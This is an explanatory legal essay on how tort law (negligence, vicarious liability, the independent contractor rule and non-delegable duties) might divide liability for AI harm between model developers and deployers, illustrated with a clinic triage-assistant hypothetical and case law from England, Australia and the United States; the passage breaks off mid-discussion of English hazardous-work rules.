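# Dividing Liability for AI Harm Between Model Developers and Deployers: Non-Delegable Duties, Contractors and Joint Employers

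## The firms behind an AI system and the ordinary rules of liability

Liability for AI harm concerns who must legally compensate a person injured by an AI system. This is hard to decide partly because one firm rarely makes and runs the whole system. A developer trains a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that learns from broad data and can serve as the base for many products. A deployer, such as a bank, an airline or a clinic, then uses a system based on that model in its own business. Anyone the system injures has two possible defendants, and each can blame the other.

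Few statutes yet settle which firm pays when an AI system causes harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects tort law to govern most of the risks of AI development in the United States until legislators enact more comprehensive rules. Tort law is the mostly judge-made set of rules under which people who wrongfully injure others must pay compensation. Judges developed much of it in cases about carriages, building sites and hospitals, and much of it covers what happens when one business hands part of its work to another.

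### How a foundation model reaches the public

A developer first gathers a large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and secures the computing power to process it. A training program then feeds the model fragments of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. After this stage, the model can do little except continue a text. The developer then makes it more useful through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards better answers. The developer also trains the model for safety at this stage, for example to refuse certain requests.

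Ramakrishnan points out that no engineer specifies the finished model's behavior line by line and that humans largely cannot interpret its weights. A developer therefore learns about many flaws only by testing the model and watching what happens after release. This affects what a court can expect the developer to have known.

Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights to themselves. They sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets another firm's software send the model inputs and receive outputs. This lets the developer watch for suspicious patterns of use, demand proof of age or profession before unlocking some capabilities, and cut a customer off. The customer may be able to fine-tune its own copy of the model, but the developer can withdraw that too. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download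 and run the model, and the developer loses most of its power to supervise it.

There is often an intermediate firm between the developer and the deployer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developers" for firms and individuals who fine-tune someone else's model or add scaffolding (software that links the model to tools and structures its work). There are many such developers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits these changes, grew from over 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) reports that vendors of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks) also mostly buy their models from outside providers or derive them from open-source projects. The chain also includes cloud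 companies, data suppliers, hosting sites and app stores, and one company can fill several of these roles.

The deployer usually adds the last layer. It may write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. It also chooses which records the system can reach, who may use it, and whether staff check the answers.

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
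|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and test results; with an API, patterns of use across customers | The weights and built-in safeguards; with an API, whether a customer keeps access |
| Intermediate firm | Its own additions and tests, but only part of how the developer trained the model | Scaffolding; fine-tuning within the developer's limits, or the whole model if it holds the weights |
| Deployer | Its own instructions, its users and what happens to them | System prompt, data connections, staff checks, and whether to use AI for the task at all |
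| User | The answer on the screen | The question |

No firm in an AI supply chain sees all of it. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safety training, so an intermediate firm can damage a safeguard without knowing it. The developer, in turn, is unlikely to foresee every change that thousands of customers might make. A firm that holds the model's weights may be able to find and repair problems that a firm with only API access cannot, so a court deciding who could have prevented an injury has to ask how the developer released the model.

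### Negligence

Negligence is the ordinary route to compensation for an accident, and it has four elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the defendant did less than a reasonable person or firm would have done.
- **Causation:** the breach brought about the injury, and an injury of that kind was foreseeable.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss for which courts award compensation. Bodily injury qualifies. Purely financial loss and distress qualify only in narrow circumstances.

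Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law. Product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for some defects without proof of carelessness, may also apply. That depends on whether software counts as a product, a question Ramakrishnan says no state court has clearly resolved.

English lawyers have been fairly confident that the existing rules can handle AI harm. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports on a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special regime. Burges Salmon's summary of the statement, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that few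 AI liability cases have yet reached the courts, so the conclusion has little case law behind it.

### Paying for someone else's carelessness

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong even if the first person was not at fault. The standard case is employment. If a hospital porter carelessly drops a patient, the hospital pays, however well it trained the porter. Vicarious liability applies only when a legal person has done wrong. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* summarizes the Taskforce's reading of English law, on which an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does. An employer can still be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using it.

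An independent contractor runs their own business and takes on work to produce a result. Unlike an employer, a business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. This rule grew out of disputes over hired horses. In *Laugher v Pointer* (1826), a carriage owner hired a pair of horses for the day from a man who also supplied the driver, and the driver's negligence injured someone else's horse. The carriage owner did not have to pay. Mr Justice Littledale reasoned that the driver was the servant of the man who supplied the horses or of the carriage owner, "but not the servant of one and the other".

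Baron Parke took the same view in *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), another case about a private carriage with a hired driver, and lawyers still cite it for the rule. In *Wood v. Cobb*, Chief Justice Bigelow of Massachusetts called the point "too well settled to admit of debate". The rule still held in 2020, when the UK Supreme Court decided that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for sexual assaults by a self-employed doctor it had engaged to carry out medical assessments.

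The usual justification is that the hirer does not control how the contractor works. Bigelow stressed that the defendants in *Wood v. Cobb* had no command over how the driver did the work, and according to Gabison and Xian, US courts still look at the contract and the control the hirer exercised. A hirer can be liable for its own fault if it chose the contractor carelessly or failed to supervise. The main exception to the rule is the non-delegable duty, a duty to see that care is taken, which its holder still owes after entrusting the work to someone else.

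A clinic that licenses a foundation model looks more like the carriage owner than like an employer, since it has no say in how the developer trains the model. Under the ordinary rule, then, neither the clinic nor the developer is liable for the other's carelessness. Littledale's rule that one party or the other is liable, but not both, fits AI poorly, though, because the developer's training and the clinic's instructions both shape the same answer. English judges have since relaxed that rule even for human workers. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal held two firms vicariously liable for one fitter's mate.

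### A clinic, a licensed model and a patient with chest pain

Suppose a clinic licenses a foundation model through an API and uses it to build a triage assistant that answers patients' messages out of hours. One evening a patient reports chest pain, and the assistant tells the patient to wait until morning. The patient is having a heart attack, and the delay causes $1 million of harm in treatment costs, lost earnings and suffering. Assume that prompt care would have prevented the whole loss and that the patient did nothing wrong. This case has four variants.

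- **(a) The developer ignored a known flaw.** Its own tests showed that the model often plays down chest pain, and it released the model without a fix or a warning. The clinic took reasonable care.
- **(b) The clinic removed an instruction to refer urgent cases.** The system prompt had told the assistant to send such patients to emergency care, and a member of staff deleted the line because it produced too many referrals. The developer took reasonable care.
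- **(c) Both were careless.** The developer ignored the flaw and the clinic deleted the instruction.
- **(d) Neither was careless.** The developer tested the model properly, the clinic kept the instruction and monitored the assistant, and the assistant gave the wrong answer anyway.

If only the developer was careless, the patient has a negligence claim against a distant company but, under the contractor rule, none against the clinic that was supposed to look after them. If only the clinic was careless, it is vicariously liable for the employee who deleted the line. The patient might still argue that a careful developer would have built in a safeguard that no customer could switch off.

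Variant (c) brings in the rules for sharing a loss. Suppose a court puts 60 percent of the fault on the developer and 40 percent on the clinic. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from either firm, and the firm that pays must then recover the other's share through a claim called contribution. A clinic that had paid everything would seek $600,000 from the developer. Under proportionate liability, the patient can collect only $600,000 from the developer and $400,000 from the clinic. The choice matters most when one firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages. If the developer has nothing, the clinic bears the missing $600,000 under joint and several liability, and the patient bears it under proportionate liability.

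The two firms may also have agreed between themselves who bears the loss. An indemnity is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover another party's liability. If the clinic agreed to indemnify the developer against all claims over the assistant, in words clear enough to cover the developer's own carelessness, the clinic could end up paying the $1 million even in variant (a). The law firm Ashurst lists indemnities, warranties and liability caps as the usual tools for shifting risk between firms in a supply chain. The patient signed none of these contracts, so they mainly affect which firm finally pays.

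If neither firm was careless, the patient cannot recover damages under negligence law. Only some form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault, would shift the loss.

In practice the patient will have only a message telling them to wait, and will not know which variant they are in. The evidence of a known flaw is in the developer's test records, and the evidence of a deleted instruction is in the clinic's files. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs harmed by egregious model behavior will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but thinks the cost of finding it will lower settlements and deter some people from suing. He proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. This would help the patient against the developer in variant (a), but it would also expose a careful developer in variant (d) to the risk that a jury wrongly infers carelessness.

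### An unsettled question in late 2026

US officials have recently emphasized these rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The same month, he told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). By October, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules.

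The legal experts Eastland consulted were much less sure that existing law is adequate. There are few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes or how careful a developer must be, and a model's behavior depends on both the developer and whoever deploys it. Members of Congress already had liability bills in draft, and after the November midterms Democrats were preparing more, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported. Bessent's principle works well enough for the developer that ignored a known flaw, but it does not settle what happens when a clinic deletes the instruction or how two careless firms should split $1 million.

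## Duties that stay with whoever takes charge of a vulnerable person

When only the developer was careless, the contractor rule leaves the patient with no claim against the clinic. A non-delegable duty can reverse that result, because its holder must make sure that whoever does the work takes care. If the contractor is careless, the holder has broken its own duty, even if it chose the contractor sensibly.

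Two decisions about people in someone else's care set out much of the modern law. The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a school swimming lesson, and the High Court of Australia's *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese* (2026) concerned sexual abuse by a priest. Other non-delegable duties apply to dangerous work and follow different rules.

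### How it differs from vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, whereas the holder of a non-delegable duty pays for breaching a duty it personally owed the victim. Either can be liable even if it took proper care itself, so the distinction can seem purely verbal. Low (2015), in *Non-delegable Duty of Care*, asks whether the two doctrines should merge, since they achieve the same practical result.

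Vicarious liability depends on the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, so in an AI case a court would have to ask whether a software company resembles an employee. Under a non-delegable duty, the court instead asks what the clinic took on when it accepted the patient, because the duty depends on the defendant's relationship with the victim.

Whoever takes charge of a vulnerable person can also be liable for the negligence of a contractor who owed that person no duty. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, in a 1995 case that *Woodland* quotes, said that a hospital could breach its duty to a patient through the negligence of staff who owed the patient no duty of their own. A developer several contracts away from a clinic's patient may well argue that it owed the patient no duty, but on this view the clinic could still be liable even if that argument succeeded.

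The name "non-delegable" causes some confusion, since the holder of the duty may delegate the work and usually does. Justice Edelman, one of the judges in *AA*, calls the label a misnomer. The holder has not breached the duty if everyone took reasonable care and the injury happened anyway.

### From party walls to hospital wards

Lord Blackburn developed the idea in nineteenth-century disputes between neighbors. In *Dalton v Angus* (1881), a contractor's work on one owner's land removed the support for the land next door. Blackburn accepted the contractor rule from *Quarman v Burnett*, but he said that when the job itself puts a legal duty on the hirer, the hirer cannot escape that duty by giving the job to a contractor. The hirer can ask the contractor for an indemnity, but the injured neighbor can still sue the hirer.

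Two years later, in *Hughes v Percival*, a builder cut into the wall between two houses and part of each collapsed. Blackburn held that the owner who had hired the builder had to see that the people working on the wall used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee the wall against all harm. Courts still describe the duty in much the same way.

Judges then extended this kind of duty to employers. Under the doctrine of common employment, a worker could not make the employer pay for an injury caused by a fellow worker's negligence. The House of Lords avoided this rule in *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938) by holding that the employer personally owed its workers a safe system of work, and that appointing a competent manager to run the mine did not fulfil that duty. Parliament abolished common employment in 1948, but the personal duty survived, and in 1987 the House of Lords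 confirmed that it covers work an employer hands to an independent contractor.

English courts took longer to impose a non-delegable duty on hospitals. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), Lord Justice Denning argued that a hospital which accepts a patient is liable for negligent treatment whether the doctor is an employee or a contractor. The other two judges decided the case on ordinary vicarious liability, and no English court based a decision on Denning's view for the next sixty years.

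The High Court of Australia took it up sooner. In *Introvigne* (1982), the federal government had set up a school in the Australian Capital Territory that New South Wales ran with its own teachers. When a pupil was injured, the federal government was liable even though it could not direct the teachers. Two years later, in *Kondis v State Transport Authority*, Justice Mason identified what employers, schools and hospitals had in common, and judges in both countries still use his answer. Each had taken on the care, supervision or control of other people or their property, or stood in a position that amounted to assuming particular responsibility for their safety. The person at risk might also reasonably expect the defendant to see that due care was taken.

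### The swimming lesson and the five features

In July 2000 a ten-year-old from a state school in Essex got into difficulty during a swimming lesson at a public pool and suffered a serious brain injury. The lesson took place in school hours and was part of the curriculum. A contractor, Beryl Stopford, supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard through a business called Direct Swimming Services. Neither worked for the school or the council responsible for it. The pupil alleged that both had been negligent and that the council was liable for their negligence.

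Two lower courts threw out that part of the claim before trial. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it, without deciding whether anyone had actually been negligent. Lord Sumption said that, leaving aside cases about hazards and highways, the existing non-delegable duties shared five features:

1. The claimant depends especially heavily on the defendant for protection from injury, as patients and children do. Prisoners and care-home residents are likely to qualify too.
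2. The claimant was already in the defendant's custody, charge or care before the negligent act. From that relationship a court can infer that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant, which is more than a duty not to cause injury.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or gives it to employees or outsiders.
4. The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of its protective duty, together with the care and control of the claimant that go with it.
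5. The outsider was negligent in performing that very function.

The swimming lesson had all of these features. The pupil was a child legally required to be in education, the school had charge of the pupil during the lesson, and neither the pupil nor the parents chose the contractor. Teaching and supervision were the school's own job, and the alleged negligence was in how they were carried out.

Sumption rejected an earlier judge's suggestion that the defendant must control the place where the injury happens. Defendants often have no control over how or where a contractor works, which is the usual reason for excusing them. The holder of a non-delegable duty is liable anyway, because it had control over the claimant. The clinic's inability to influence the developer's training is therefore a poor defence here, though it would be a good one under the ordinary contractor rule.

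Lady Hale, who agreed with Sumption, compared three ten-year-olds who suffer the same injury in equally careless swimming lessons. One attends a private school and can sue the school under its contract. Another attends a state school that employs its own swimming teachers, so vicarious liability applies. The third attends a state school that uses a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she has no claim against her school. Hale thought this difference would baffle ordinary people. She also pointed out that public bodies had mostly been liable for such injuries until they began outsourcing the work, so the ruling did not add much to their burden.

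*Woodland* did not greatly expand non-delegable duties. Low thinks that its requirements of a prior relationship, a positive duty and an integral function are hard to meet, and that the decision may even have narrowed some older categories. His example is *BNM v National University of Singapore*, in which an employee drowned in the employer's pool. The Singapore High Court applied the five features, found most of them missing, and held that the employer could delegate its duty to provide qualified lifeguards.

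### Where the duty stops

Sumption worried about "the exception" eating up the rule, and most of his limits come from asking exactly what the defendant took on.

A defendant may have a duty to perform a task or only to arrange for someone else to do it. In *Myton v Woods* (1980), an education authority hired a taxi firm to drive children to and from school. The authority had a legal duty to arrange and pay for transport but not to provide it, so it was not liable for the taxi firm's negligence. For the same reason, the Ministry of Defence was not liable when a hospital it had contracted with treated a soldier's family negligently. The trial judge had found no sound basis for thinking that the army provided hospital treatment rather than arranging it.

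Whether a school is liable for someone else's negligence depends partly on who has charge of the pupils. Hale said that a school would not normally be liable for a bus driver's negligence, but might be if it had undertaken to provide the transport and had put the pupils in the driver's charge instead of a teacher's. Neither judge would hold a school liable for a zoo's negligence when pupils visit with their teachers, because the school does not hand control of the children to the zoo.

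A hospital's non-delegable duty comes from having a patient in its care, and handling a sample is not enough. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2010), a hospital sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory, and the claim concerned the laboratory's work. The hospital owed no non-delegable duty over the analysis because it was not treating the person concerned.

The contractor's negligence must also lie in the delegated work itself. If a contractor's nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the negligence is in the treatment that the hospital undertook to provide. If a technician installing the clinic's software drops a laptop on a patient's foot, lawyers call that carelessness "collateral" to the delegated work, and the patient would normally have to sue the technician or the technician's employer.

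Finally, Sumption said that courts should impose the duty on schools only so far as it is "fair, just and reasonable", because providers of critical public services have limited money. Low questions whether this limit is needed on top of the five demanding requirements, and whether it applies only to public services. If it does, a private clinic could not rely on it.

Two later English cases show how these limits operate. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), a council had placed a child with foster parents who abused her. The Supreme Court held that the council owed no non-delegable duty over the foster parents' daily care, since its task was to arrange and monitor that care, but a majority held it vicariously liable. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), a patient complained of negligent treatment by self-employed dentists at a practice that Dr. Rattan owned. The Court of Appeal held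 that Rattan owed her a non-delegable duty but was not vicariously liable for the dentists. *Hughes* is the more useful guide for a clinic that buys in AI, because the claimant only had to be a patient of the practice and did not have to prove any unusual frailty.

### Does the label explain anything?

The best-known critic of these duties is Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar who attacked them in his 1956 article *Liability for Independent Contractors*. He objected that judges called a duty non-delegable without saying why. On that view, the label is just another way of saying that the hirer must pay. Critics also complained that negligence law requires people to be careful themselves, which is different from a duty to ensure that others are careful.

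Mason replied in *Introvigne* that the law had long put special duties on people in particular positions, such as occupiers of land, and that the reason for including schools was obvious, since children are immature and inexperienced and get into trouble. In *Woodland*, Sumption called Williams's criticism unfair because the facts of the hospital cases made the reasons reasonably clear and the Australian judges had since spelled them out.

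These replies seem right for pupils and hospital patients, but they are less helpful in predicting new cases. Sumption conceded that English law has no single theory of when non-delegable duties arise, and his features describe past cases more than they explain them. The fourth feature is also a little circular, because it depends on whether the contractor was doing part of what the defendant had undertaken, and the scope of that undertaking is often what the parties dispute.

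Edelman offers a fuller theory in *AA*. He separates duties that the law imposes on everyone from duties that a person assumes by words, conduct or position. A non-delegable duty is of the second kind, and its holder has in effect undertaken that others will take care too. A court works out the extent of the undertaking much as it would interpret a contract. This theory answers Williams better than a list does, though it leaves judges plenty of room to disagree about what a defendant implicitly undertook.

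Williams also had a practical objection. He thought the person at fault should pay, and observed that contractors are often far richer than the people who hire them. Hale answered that large organizations now outsource to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. She was probably right about swimming teachers. Both situations occur in AI. A small clinic that licenses a model from one of the largest developers fits Williams's description, while a hospital group that buys a triage product from a start-up fits Hale's.

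### When the delegate does harm on purpose

Until 2026, a non-delegable duty in Australian law could not cover a delegate's intentional crime. A majority of the High Court of Australia set that limit in *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), which concerned sexual assaults on primary-school pupils by their teachers. The judges feared that schools would otherwise become insurers of their pupils and that the duty would make vicarious liability redundant.

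*AA* reopened the question. In 1969 Father Ronald Pickin, a Catholic priest, taught scripture at a state high school and invited boys from the school to his church residence on Friday nights. He gave them alcohol and sexually assaulted AA, who was 13. AA sued the diocese in 2024. He could not rely on vicarious liability, because in *Bird v DP* (2024) the High Court had confined it to employees. The New South Wales Court of Appeal had also rejected his ordinary negligence claim. Justice Gordon agreed on that point, finding no proof that the diocese knew, or ought to have known, that Pickin was a danger to children.

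That left the non-delegable duty. In February 2026 the High Court of Australia overruled *Lepore*'s rule that this duty does not cover deliberate harm by a delegate, and held the diocese liable. The majority thought the old rule incoherent because it would have made a school liable if a teacher carelessly let a stranger hurt a child, but not if the teacher deliberately hurt the child. Lord Reed had said in *Armes* that such a result "can hardly be right", and the Australian judges agreed. A delegate who deliberately injures someone in their care has failed to take reasonable care of them.

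Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones, who wrote jointly, were at pains to limit the ruling:

- The diocese or its delegate must have failed to take reasonable care, and the failure must have caused the harm. A school is not liable merely because a pupil gets hurt on its grounds.
- The harm must be of a foreseeable kind, and the victim must have been particularly vulnerable to it.
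- The child must have been in the priest's care because he was acting, or claiming to act, as a priest of the diocese. If the child was there for an unrelated reason, his being a priest would be incidental.

They did not confine the duty to church property, because a priest can have charge of a child in a school or a car. Gordon more cautiously recognized a duty to child parishioners in a priest's care at the church residence and left other situations for later cases.

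*High Court expands institutional liability for historic child abuse* (Panagoda and Gorman, 2026) reports that two of the seven judges, Steward and Gleeson, dissented. Steward accepted that the abuse had happened and agreed with the general test for a non-delegable duty, but he concluded that the diocese had owed AA no such duty. He therefore did not need to decide whether *Lepore* was wrong. His dissent shows that judges who agree on the test can still disagree about whether a particular relationship meets it.

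Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) describes the result in *AA* as an expansion of strict liability, but according to the joint judgment the duty does not impose absolute liability. Both descriptions are defensible, because the duty-holder can be liable without any fault of its own, but only if the delegate was at fault. The question has already arisen outside abuse cases. According to Carter Newell's *Whose Worker Is It Anyway?*, Justice Cavanagh in *Ward v Endeavour Coal* identified liability without any fault by the duty-holder as the relevant question and looked to *AA* for guidance.

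Kennedys' *Scope of Non-Delegable Duties of Care Refined* suggests that *AA* gives claimants another way to hold institutions liable now that *Bird* has narrowed vicarious liability. AA recovered less this way, however, because a New South Wales statute caps damages for personal injury. The trial judge had treated vicarious liability for an intentional assault as outside the cap, but the diocese was liable for breaching its own duty, so the cap applied and the award fell from A$636,480 to A$335,960.

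*AA* removes a possible defense for deployers in Australia. Suppose an engineer at a clinic's outside triage provider sabotages the system so that it turns away urgent cases. If the clinic owed its patients a non-delegable duty over triage and harm of that kind was foreseeable, the clinic could not escape liability merely because the engineer acted on purpose. Lord Reed's remarks in *Armes* support the same conclusion in England.

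### The clinic and the refund chatbot

The five features are easier to apply to AI after applying them to people. Suppose the clinic had hired an outside nursing company to answer messages at night, and one of its nurses carelessly told the patient with chest pain to wait until morning. After *Woodland* and *Hughes*, an English court would very probably hold the clinic liable. Now suppose a shop hires an outside call center, and an agent carelessly gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a $200 coffee machine, so the customer misses the real deadline and loses the refund. It would be odd to say the shop had taken the customer into its care.

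Replacing the nurse and the agent with software leaves most of this analysis unchanged.

| Feature | Clinic's triage assistant | Shop's refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable or dependent claimant | Yes, a patient seeking medical help | No, an ordinary customer |
| Already in the defendant's care | Yes, if the clinic has accepted the person as a patient | No |
| No say in how the defendant does the work | Yes | Yes |
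| Defendant handed over an integral part of its protective duty | Probably, if software or its developer can be a delegate | No, because the shop has no protective duty to hand over |
| Negligence in that very function | Yes, if the developer ignored a known flaw in how the model handles chest pain | Possibly, but the other features are missing |

The weakest part of the patient's case against the clinic is custody. Someone typing a message at home is not under the clinic's control in the way that a child in a pool is under a teacher's. But Sumption's wording includes "care", and dental patients like the one in *Hughes* go home between appointments. The clinic also influences what the patient does next, since people tend to follow medical advice. Edelman gives the related example of a stranger who calls to a trusting young child from across a road. The child's trust gives the stranger some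 control, and from that a court can infer an undertaking to call with care.

How the clinic offers the service could change the answer. If it puts the assistant on a public website and a person it has never treated asks about chest pain, the case is closer to *Farraj*. If it tells patients that a separate company provides night-time advice and gives them that company's number, it may only have arranged the service, as in *Myton*. A clinic that runs the assistant under its own name, for its own patients, with access to their records, would find it hard to argue that it only arranged the service. Deployers' lawyers will probably want the terms of use to say "arranged", but the Ministry of Defence case suggests that courts look at who was really providing the care.

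If the duty applies, it matters most when the developer ignored a known flaw and the clinic did nothing wrong. The patient could then recover the full $1 million from the clinic, which would have to pursue the developer for reimbursement. If the clinic deleted the instruction to refer urgent cases, it is liable anyway and the duty adds little. If nobody was careless, the patient still gets nothing. Whether the duty applies depends on whether a court would treat the model or its developer as a delegate, and none of the features on Sumption's list settles that question.

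Several other uses of AI are more like the clinic than the shop. A care home might use software to decide which residents need checking at night, a prison to screen new arrivals for suicide risk, and a school to supervise pupils online. In each case the institution already has charge of the person and is delegating part of the job of keeping them safe.

The shop's customer has possible remedies that don't depend on a non-delegable duty. The contract of sale or consumer law may require the refund, and the shop may be liable for a misleading statement that it made through its chatbot. Edelman's theory leaves a little room to argue for a non-delegable duty as well, because a business can assume responsibility for someone's money as well as their body. A firm that holds itself out as giving careful financial advice might undertake that its contractors will be careful too, but answering a question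 about a coffee machine falls far short of such an undertaking. The shop's position would change if the customer left the machine for repair, since a business that takes charge of someone's property can owe a non-delegable duty to look after it. That duty would cover a repairer who broke or stole the machine, but not a chatbot that got the refund deadline wrong.

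## Duties that stay with the hirer because the work is dangerous or a statute says so

Suppose a delivery company's driverless van hits a pedestrian. The company had never taken charge of the pedestrian, so most of Sumption's five features are missing. If the software supplier was careless and the company was not, the pedestrian can recover from the company only through a different kind of non-delegable duty, based on the danger of the activity or on a safety statute. In *Woodland*, the UK Supreme Court called the cases on hazardous work a "large, varied and anomalous class" but did not consider them further, because the case concerned a swimming lesson, which is not exceptionally dangerous. American judges have used these duties much more.

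### The American list of exceptions

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes Restatements, which set out judge-made law as numbered rules. Courts often follow them but do not have to. Section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts contains the ordinary contractor rule, and sections 410 to 429 contain the exceptions. The second volume of *Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, part of the Restatement (Third), covers the same rules in sections 55 to 65. Courts still cite both Restatements.

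Only some of these rules create true non-delegable duties, which make the hirer liable for the contractor's carelessness even if the hirer itself was careful. Under the others, the hirer is liable only if it was careless itself. The examples below assume that a software supplier can count as a contractor.

| Rule in the Restatement (Second) | Whose carelessness | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
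| Careless selection (411) | Hirer's | A clinic licenses a triage model without asking whether anyone has tested it on medical questions |
| No provision for special precautions (413) | Hirer's | The clinic knows urgent messages need special handling but neither arranges it nor requires it by contract |
| Retained control (414) | Hirer's | The clinic keeps control of the supplier's safety settings and uses it carelessly |
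| Peculiar risk (416) and inherent danger (427) | Contractor's | A supplier skips a precaution that the particular job calls for |
| Equipment that is deadly unless well maintained (423) | Contractor's | A supplier botches an update to the van's driving software |
| Safeguards required by statute (424) | Contractor's | A supplier leaves out a safeguard that the law requires the clinic to provide |

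Sections 413 and 416 can apply to the same job. In *Van Fossen v. MidAmerican Energy Company*, the Iowa Supreme Court explained that a hirer can satisfy section 413 by making the contractor responsible for the precautions. Under section 416, the hirer may still be liable if the contractor ignores them.

A "peculiar" risk is one particular to the job, not necessarily a strange one. Judges disagree about which jobs qualify, as *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (Powers, 2026) shows. A dealer had hired a trucking company to deliver a shed 14 feet wide. As the truck passed through roadworks in upstate New York, the shed struck and severely injured a construction worker. Justice Powers and three colleagues held that the dealer was not liable for any carelessness by the trucking company. The worker complained that the driver had not watched where he was going and had crossed into another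 lane, which can happen with any vehicle. The load needed a special permit, but the majority did not think that regulating an activity makes it inherently dangerous.

The dealer's owner had also testified that he did not really know whether the trucking company was safe. That testimony might have supported a negligent hiring claim, but the worker never made one.

Justice Fisher dissented, quoting an illustration from the Restatement. A firm that hires a trucker to carry ordinary goods is not liable if the trucker fails to inspect the truck's brakes, because any truck needs working brakes. If the cargo is giant logs weighing several tons, the firm is liable if the trucker fails to anchor them. Fisher thought a jury should decide whether the shed was more like the logs. He also noted that under New York precedents washing a rubber mat on a sidewalk may be inherently dangerous, while hauling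 gravel over hilly, unpaved roads may not be. Those two results would give a deployer little help in predicting its liability.

### The careful driver with bad brakes

The leading case on equipment is *Maloney v. Rath* (Traynor, 1968), decided by the Supreme Court of California. Peter Evanchik of Pete's Chevron Station completely overhauled the brakes on Ramona Rath's car but installed a hydraulic hose badly, and it began to rub against the right front wheel. After a separate collision some weeks later, he inspected and repaired the car but did nothing to the brakes. About two weeks after that collision, Rath turned into a left-turn lane behind Kathleen Maloney, who was waiting at a traffic light. When Rath pressed the brake pedal, the hose burst and her car hit Maloney's.

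California's Vehicle Code required every car to have working brakes, and Rath's violation created a presumption that she had been negligent. She rebutted it and won in the trial court, because the overhaul was only three months old, the brakes had given no warning, and only a mechanic would have noticed the fault.

Maloney asked the Supreme Court of California to make drivers strictly liable for brake failure or, alternatively, to make their duty to maintain the brakes non-delegable. Chief Justice Traynor refused to impose strict liability. He admitted that it looked simple to apply on these facts but thought other cases might be harder. A car's brakes and the stoplight of the car in front might fail together, or a pedestrian might trip on broken pavement and cause one driver to swerve into another who was speeding. "Who is to be strictly liable to whom in such cases?" he asked. Negligence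 law already had rules for such accidents, but strict liability would need new ones, and Traynor expected insurance settlements to become chaotic while courts developed them. He left that change to the legislature.

Traynor held that Rath's duty was non-delegable, relying on sections 423 and 424. He reasoned that the owner benefits most from the car, chooses the mechanic, and can insist on one who can pay and will promise an indemnity, and that the cost of the owner's liability insurance is properly a cost of driving. He added that this kind of duty reduces the need for strict liability, because it makes victims of negligence more likely to find a defendant who can pay. The court ordered a new trial on damages only, with one judge dissenting.

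Even when a duty is non-delegable, someone must have been negligent for the hirer to be liable. The companion case *Clark v. Dziabas*, 69 Cal. 2d 449 (1968), also concerned failed brakes. A shock absorber had rubbed against a brake line where somebody had once soldered it. An expert called the soldering "very amateurish", but the Supreme Court of California had no evidence of who had done it or when. It gave the owner a chance to prove that the defect was there before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection after the purchase would not have found it. If he proved both, neither he nor anyone he had employed to maintain the brakes would have been negligent, and he would not have breached his duty.

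### England's retreat from "extra-hazardous" work

English courts once applied a broad rule that made hirers liable for dangerous work done by their contractors. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. The photographers lit the room with burning magnesium powder and set fire to the curtains, and the Court of Appeal held the company liable to the cinema's owner. According to an Estates Gazette case report, the rule covered work that was dangerous by nature, even if it would do no harm when done with care and skill. The hirer could not escape liability by requiring the contractor to take precautions.

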